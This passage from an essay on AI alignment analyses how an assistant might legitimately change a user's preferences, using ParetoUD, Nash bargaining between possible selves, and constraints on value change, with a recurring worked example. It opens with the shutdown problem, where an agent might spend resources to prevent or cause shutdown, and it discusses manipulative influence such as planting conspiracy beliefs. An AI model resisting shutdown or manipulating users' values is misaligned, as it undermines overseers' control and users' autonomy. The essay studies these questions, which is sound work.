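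*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* starts from the behaviour we want, which is for the agent to turn down every chance to spend resources on getting someone to press the button or on preventing it. An agent that behaves this way could be indifferent between the button being pressed and not being pressed, or it could lack a preference without being indifferent. The online essay *The shutdown problem* calls the second possibility a "preferential gap". Slightly improving one option shows the difference. If Ana's assistant is indifferent between the orchestra and the farm, an extra 0.1 for the farm makes it prefer the farm. If it has a preferential gap, it can prefer the improved farm to the original and still have no preference between either farm and the orchestra. Assigning a single number to each outcome can't represent these preferences, so an agent with a preferential gap doesn't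 maximise a utility function.

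## Requiring agreement or a bargain between the versions

An agent will have preferential gaps like this if it counts one outcome as better than another only when no version of the person disagrees. The musician prefers the city orchestra to the chamber group and the gardener doesn't mind either way, so an assistant following this rule prefers the orchestra. The musician and the gardener disagree about whether the orchestra is better than the farm, so the assistant has no preference between those. The rule only compares numbers from the same utility function, so it doesn't need an exchange rate or a common zero for u and v.

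Carroll and colleagues turn this idea into an objective. They don't try to prevent all influence. Instead, they ask whether any version of the person would rather the system didn't exist. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when the person in cognitive state θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring. Doing nothing always counts as unambiguously desirable, so Carroll and colleagues also require the policy to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is at least as good for every version and better for at least one. They call the combined objective ParetoUD.

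In Ana's case, inaction leads to the chamber group, which scores 9 for the musician and 0 for the gardener. The musician vetoes the country town (6) and the farm (0). The city orchestra passes, because it raises her score to 10 and leaves the gardener's at 0. The assistant can also pick the orchestra with probability p and the country town otherwise. The musician then expects 10p + 6(1 − p), which is at least 9 when p is at least 3/4. The gardener gains from any chance of the country town, so every lottery with p between 3/4 and 1 passes, and all of them are efficient. Doubling v or adding 3 to it doesn't change this range.

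The musician accepts only the gamble, though. If the assistant draws lots and the country town comes up, her score will be 6 instead of 9, and she would veto the move if the assistant applied the rule again before acting on the draw. People who accept a fair bet usually can't complain about losing it, but Ana may have grounds to complain because the assistant placed this bet for her, based on her utility function.

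Carroll and colleagues illustrate ParetoUD with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing. The undecided Taylor finds the two careers equally good, Taylor the cook would rather be a cook, and Taylor the teacher would rather be a teacher. All three think staying undecided is the worst outcome. Both careers therefore pass ParetoUD, and the assistant may pick either without knowing whether the cook would enjoy cooking more than the teacher would enjoy teaching.

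### Why inaction is often the only option left

Agreement like this is rare. Carroll and colleagues find that ParetoUD recommends the equivalent of doing nothing for Bob, Derek, Diana and the news reader. The original Bob prefers inaction to anything else the agent can do, so he vetoes every policy that would ever show him a conspiracy theory, however much the converted Bob would enjoy it. In general, if even one version strictly prefers inaction to every other option, ParetoUD cannot recommend anything else.

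Because every reachable version has a veto, an agent that can change people in more ways has less freedom to act. Suppose Ana's assistant learned how to give her preferences exactly opposite to the musician's. That version of Ana would veto the city orchestra because the musician prefers it to the chamber group. The assistant could then no longer find Ana a better job, even if it didn't intend to use its new ability. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

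*Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. That is probably true, but the paper overstates the point by suggesting that inaction always satisfies the objective. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but not always efficient. Every version of Taylor prefers both careers to inaction, so ParetoUD rules inaction out. It also rules out leaving Ana in the chamber group.

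The rule can also be too permissive. Under ParetoUD, the agent should frighten the man who wanted to drink more water, a result that Carroll and colleagues find hard to assess. All his versions would rather he drank two units a day than one, so none of them objects. The anxiety makes him worse off by his own ratings, but it lowers an anxious version's ratings of both outcomes by the same amount, so it cancels out when that version compares them. Any rule that ignores constants added to the ratings will therefore leave out this kind of harm.

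### Dividing the gains

ParetoUD doesn't say which of Ana's efficient lotteries the assistant should choose. Carroll and colleagues mention that a developer could try to divide the gains over inaction fairly between the selves. Economists have a standard way of dividing gains without a common scale, the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point d, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. For two parties, it selects the available outcome x with the largest product of gains:

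(u(x) − u(d)) × (v(x) − v(d))

Neither party may end up below the disagreement point. If we replace v with kv + c, the constant c cancels in the subtraction, and k multiplies every product by the same factor. The choice therefore doesn't depend on the unit or the zero of either function.

With inaction as Ana's disagreement point, the product for a lottery between the orchestra and the country town is (4p − 3) × 5(1 − p). This is zero at p = 3/4, where the musician gains nothing, and at p = 1, where the gardener gains nothing. It is largest at p = 7/8, halfway between them. So the assistant gives Ana a 7/8 chance of the orchestra and a 1/8 chance of the country town. The expected utility is 9.5 for the musician and 0.625 for the gardener. Doubling v doubles the gardener's expected utility to 1.25 but doesn't change the lottery.

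Nash showed that this is the only solution that satisfies four axioms, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe as follows:

1. Scale invariance: rescaling anyone's utility function doesn't change the outcome.
2. Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
3. Symmetry: parties with the same utility function and the same disagreement utility end up with equal utility.
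4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

Kaczmarek and colleagues apply the Nash bargaining solution to moral uncertainty. Jane is giving away her savings and is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating any. If she divided the money equally between the theories, half would pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories. If f, c and m are the shares of the money spent on fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the theories' values are 10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m. An even split between fertility and contraception gives 0 on both theories. Spending everything on nets gives 3 on both, which is the Nash solution, and it remains the solution if we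 multiply either theory's values by ten.

Kaczmarek and colleagues see this as a defence against fanaticism, since an improbable theory can't dominate a decision just because the stakes would be astronomical if it were true. But it is a drawback for Ana, because a gardener with only a faint preference for country life would get the same 1/8 chance of it as one who longed for it. The solution discards the difference, as the zero-one and variance rules do.

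The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the largest gain each could get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. The musician could gain at most 1, from the orchestra, and the gardener at most 1.25, from a 1/4 chance of the country town. The lottery that the Nash solution selects gives each of them half of their largest gain, so the two solutions agree here.

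The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ under other disagreement points, because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replaces the fourth axiom with monotonicity, roughly the requirement that a party shouldn't lose out when new options improve what she could get. Suppose that without a deal each version would score 0, the lowest score either gives to any of the four outcomes. The Nash solution is then the country town, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a lottery with a 1/11 chance of the farm and otherwise the country town. If the city orchestra fills its vacancy, removing that option, the Nash solution stays the same but the chance of the farm rises to 1/7. The musician does worse because the best score she could have hoped for is now 9 instead of 10, even though neither lottery included the orchestra. Some economists think a bargain should respond to people's aspirations like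 this. In Ana's case, someone who wanted her on the farm could make that more likely by closing off her best musical job.

### What happens without a deal

When a union bargains with an employer, there is a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. No such fact exists when the bargaining is only a way of reaching a decision, as it is for Ana. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, face this problem with moral theories and consider several possible disagreement points. One is doing nothing. Another is a random dictator, and a third assigns each theory its worst available result, even if no single option is worst for all of them. The choice matters a great deal for Ana:

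| Disagreement point | u, v | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, leading to the chamber group | 9, 0 | 7/8 orchestra, 1/8 country town | the same |
| Inaction, if it led to the country town | 6, 5 | country town | the same |
| Coin flip between the two favourites | 5, 5 | 11/12 country town, 1/12 farm | the same |
| Worst outcome for each version | 0, 0 | country town | 10/11 country town, 1/11 farm |

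If inaction led to the country town, every alternative would be worse for one of the two women, so they would have nothing to bargain over. The result now depends on the default, as it depended on the scale under earlier rules, so whoever decides what counts as inaction can largely decide whether Ana remains a musician.

Using inaction as the default has the clear advantage that the loud factory no longer affects the result. The factory sent Ana to the farm under both the zero-one and variance rules, but here it isn't the default and neither version would agree to it. If the disagreement point were each version's worst outcome, the factory would lower the musician's disagreement value from 0 to −10, and the Nash solution would become a 5/6 chance of the farm. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by looking for the worst outcomes only among the efficient options.

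A default based on inaction can cause lock-in, just as initial reward can. If Ana already lives on the farm, the gardener vetoes every alternative. An assistant that bargained afresh each year would lock itself in similarly. If the lottery sent Ana to the country town, which has a one-in-eight chance, the town would become the next year's default and she could never return to the orchestra.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use a different default. They treat each moral theory as owning a share of the decision-maker's resources, in proportion to how likely she thinks the theory is to be true. Without a deal, she spends each share as its theory recommends. This suits a charity budget, and it could suit the $100 a month that Ana's assistant spends on music and gardening. But it would give the gardener property before she existed, and somebody would have to decide how much.

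The bargain also needs weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use each theory's probability as its weight, raising the theory's gain to that power before multiplying the gains together. With weights of 0.9 for the musician and 0.1 for the gardener, the chance of the country town would fall from 1/8 to 1/40. Splitting one theory into two identical copies makes no difference if the copies share its probability. But if we counted two almost identical gardeners and gave all three women equal weight, the chance of the country town would rise to 1/6.

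### Objections to bargaining

In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine bargaining between moral theories as an alternative to weighting each theory's values by its probability and adding them up. They connect bargaining with a proposal by Nick Bostrom and others to treat moral theories as delegates in a parliament. They find that it has some of the hoped-for advantages, but they also raise several difficulties.

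James has money to give away and can't decide between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours helping animals. Many people in his position want to split the money, and the Nash bargaining solution can recommend this even when each theory values every extra dollar equally. But it then rates giving everything to one cause, chosen by a suitably weighted coin toss, as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss instead.

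Ana's bargain consists entirely of such a toss, so the musician and the gardener don't each get part of what they want. There is a seven in eight chance that the gardener gets nothing, and a one in eight chance that Ana loses her love of music.

The method also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a gamble between two equally good options can't be better than both. The orchestra for certain and the lottery with a 1/4 chance of the country town both have a product of zero. A coin flip between them gives a 1/8 chance of the country town, which is the Nash solution. Bargaining can't differ from a weighted sum without some such violation, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat it as an objection in itself.

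They consider it a more serious problem that the result depends on how we divide up decisions. In their example, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving $1 million to homeless people and spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between two theories:

| Combined choice | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
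| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she bargains over each choice separately, with each theory's worse option as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is a coin flip both times, which gives each theory 0 on average. If she bargains over both choices together, each choice goes to the theory with more at stake in it, and both theories get 9. An assistant making thousands of decisions for Ana would have to strike one bargain over her entire life to get the full benefit, which is impractical. A fixed-weight sum gives the same answer whether the decisions are taken separately or together, provided they don't affect each other's value.

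The 2019 draft tentatively concludes that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum, but the published version treats the question as open.

### A veto for someone who may never exist

Both ParetoUD and the Nash solution give the gardener a say over lives in which she would never exist. The city orchestra passes only because she is exactly indifferent between the two musical careers. If she slightly preferred the chamber group, so that v was 0.1 for it and still 0 for the orchestra, the orchestra alone would fail. To satisfy her, the assistant would have to add a 2% chance of the country town, or something else she liked, and so could improve the musician's career only at some risk of ending it.

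Bykvist's point about lives that nobody leads applies here. If Ana plays in the city orchestra, the gardener doesn't exist and can't object. We could therefore let a version veto only policies under which that version might exist. The musician exists at the start of every policy, so she could still block the farm. The gardener would have no say over which orchestra Ana joined, and could use a veto only to stop the assistant from creating her. This would still protect Derek, because the future poet would rather the assistant had done nothing and could veto the plan to make Derek a poet.

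Limiting the veto this way also weakens the case for the Nash bargain. Under the bargain, the musician gives up half of her possible gain to give the gardener, who doesn't exist, a chance of existing and enjoying the country town. If the gardener has no claim to exist, the musician owes her nothing, and the assistant should simply find Ana a place in the orchestra. Theron Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* defends a similar asymmetry, on which the suffering in a possible life can require us not to create it, but the happiness in it can't require us to create it. Applying Pummer's view to Ana would mean deciding when a gardener's life counts as suffering, which requires a zero for v. The limited veto avoids this because it depends only on whether she would prefer the assistant's policy to inaction.

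The limit wouldn't apply if Ana were going to take up gardening anyway. The gardener would then exist even if the agent did nothing, and her interests would have the same standing as those of any other future self.

### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

All these rules use the versions' preferences and a default. Carroll and colleagues argue that no such rule can be right in every case by comparing Bob with Diana. A nudge to work out has the same scores and effects in Diana's case as a conspiracy theory has in Bob's. Once Diana is energised, she wants to be nudged even at times when she will be tired and won't want it.

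Suppose the right course is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. Any general formula that uses only the states, actions, transitions and rewards will treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a single problem that starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's, where such a formula would again be wrong about one of them. They conclude from this unidentifiability argument that even if there is exactly one correct way to act, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it.

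The argument depends on the two verdicts differing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that Diana may have every right to stay on her couch, and that nudging her against her wishes may be paternalistic. Someone who thinks the agent should leave both of them alone can consistently keep using ParetoUD or initial reward. But few people would apply that view to every case with these numbers, such as a patient who resists physiotherapy each morning and is grateful for it each afternoon.

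A better reply is that the description leaves out relevant facts. Bob and Diana differ in whether the influence deceives them, whether they would approve of it after thinking it over, and what they want from their lives as a whole. A developer could add these facts to the state or the rewards, and the two problems would then differ. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly relies on an incomplete description, but they answer that eliciting everything relevant will be very hard in practice, and that a reward-learning method could easily produce the same numbers for both people. Without a common scale for different selves, even perfectly accurate reward functions could match by coincidence.

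More accurate scores would still leave out how the change comes about. It would help to let reward functions assign scores to changes in the person as well as events in the world, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. The tired Diana could then dislike every nudge and still approve of becoming someone who exercises, and the original Bob could object to the conversion itself.

### Legitimate changes

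Someone still has to say which facts about a change matter. In the online series *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes seem fine while others seem problematic, and AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values develop. An assistant that blocked every change would fail Ammann's test by preventing legitimate ones, as the robot did when it kept its partner away from the onions.

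*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how developers should respond when people's moral judgements change over time. If someone changes her answer because she has thought harder about the information, the later answer reflects a better-formed preference and should count for more. If her answers only fluctuate, the developer should use a training method that tolerates noise. The answers alone may not show which is happening, so the developer needs to know why they changed.

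*Constructive Alignment* offers more detailed tests. It proposes five constraints on how a system may change someone:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she shouldn't strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: her expected preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
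- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs that shape her preferences shouldn't become less accurate on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Epistemic integrity distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories give him false beliefs while a workout doesn't give her any. Inner coherence may also distinguish them, if Diana's wish to stay on the couch conflicts with a long-standing commitment to getting fit. Reflective endorsement doesn't distinguish them, because the converted Bob is delighted with what happened.

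For Ana, these constraints distinguish the packet of seeds from the year of disparaging remarks. If the assistant falsely tells her that she plays badly, it violates epistemic integrity. If the remarks are accurate but relentless, bounded influence might rule them out, depending on the limits the developer sets. *Constructive Alignment* leaves open those limits, the baseline, and how to measure distance between preferences. It also accepts that how people would have developed without the system is a poor standard when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

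The constraints only determine which policies the system may consider. Among those, *Constructive Alignment* has it maximise an estimate of the person's true well-being over her whole life with the system, which includes her flourishing and how far she gets what she wants. Suppose the assistant could offer Ana an honest gardening course that she would be glad to take and that might gradually replace her love of music with a love of gardening. The offer could satisfy all five constraints, but to decide whether to make it, the assistant would still have to estimate whether she would be better off as a gardener.
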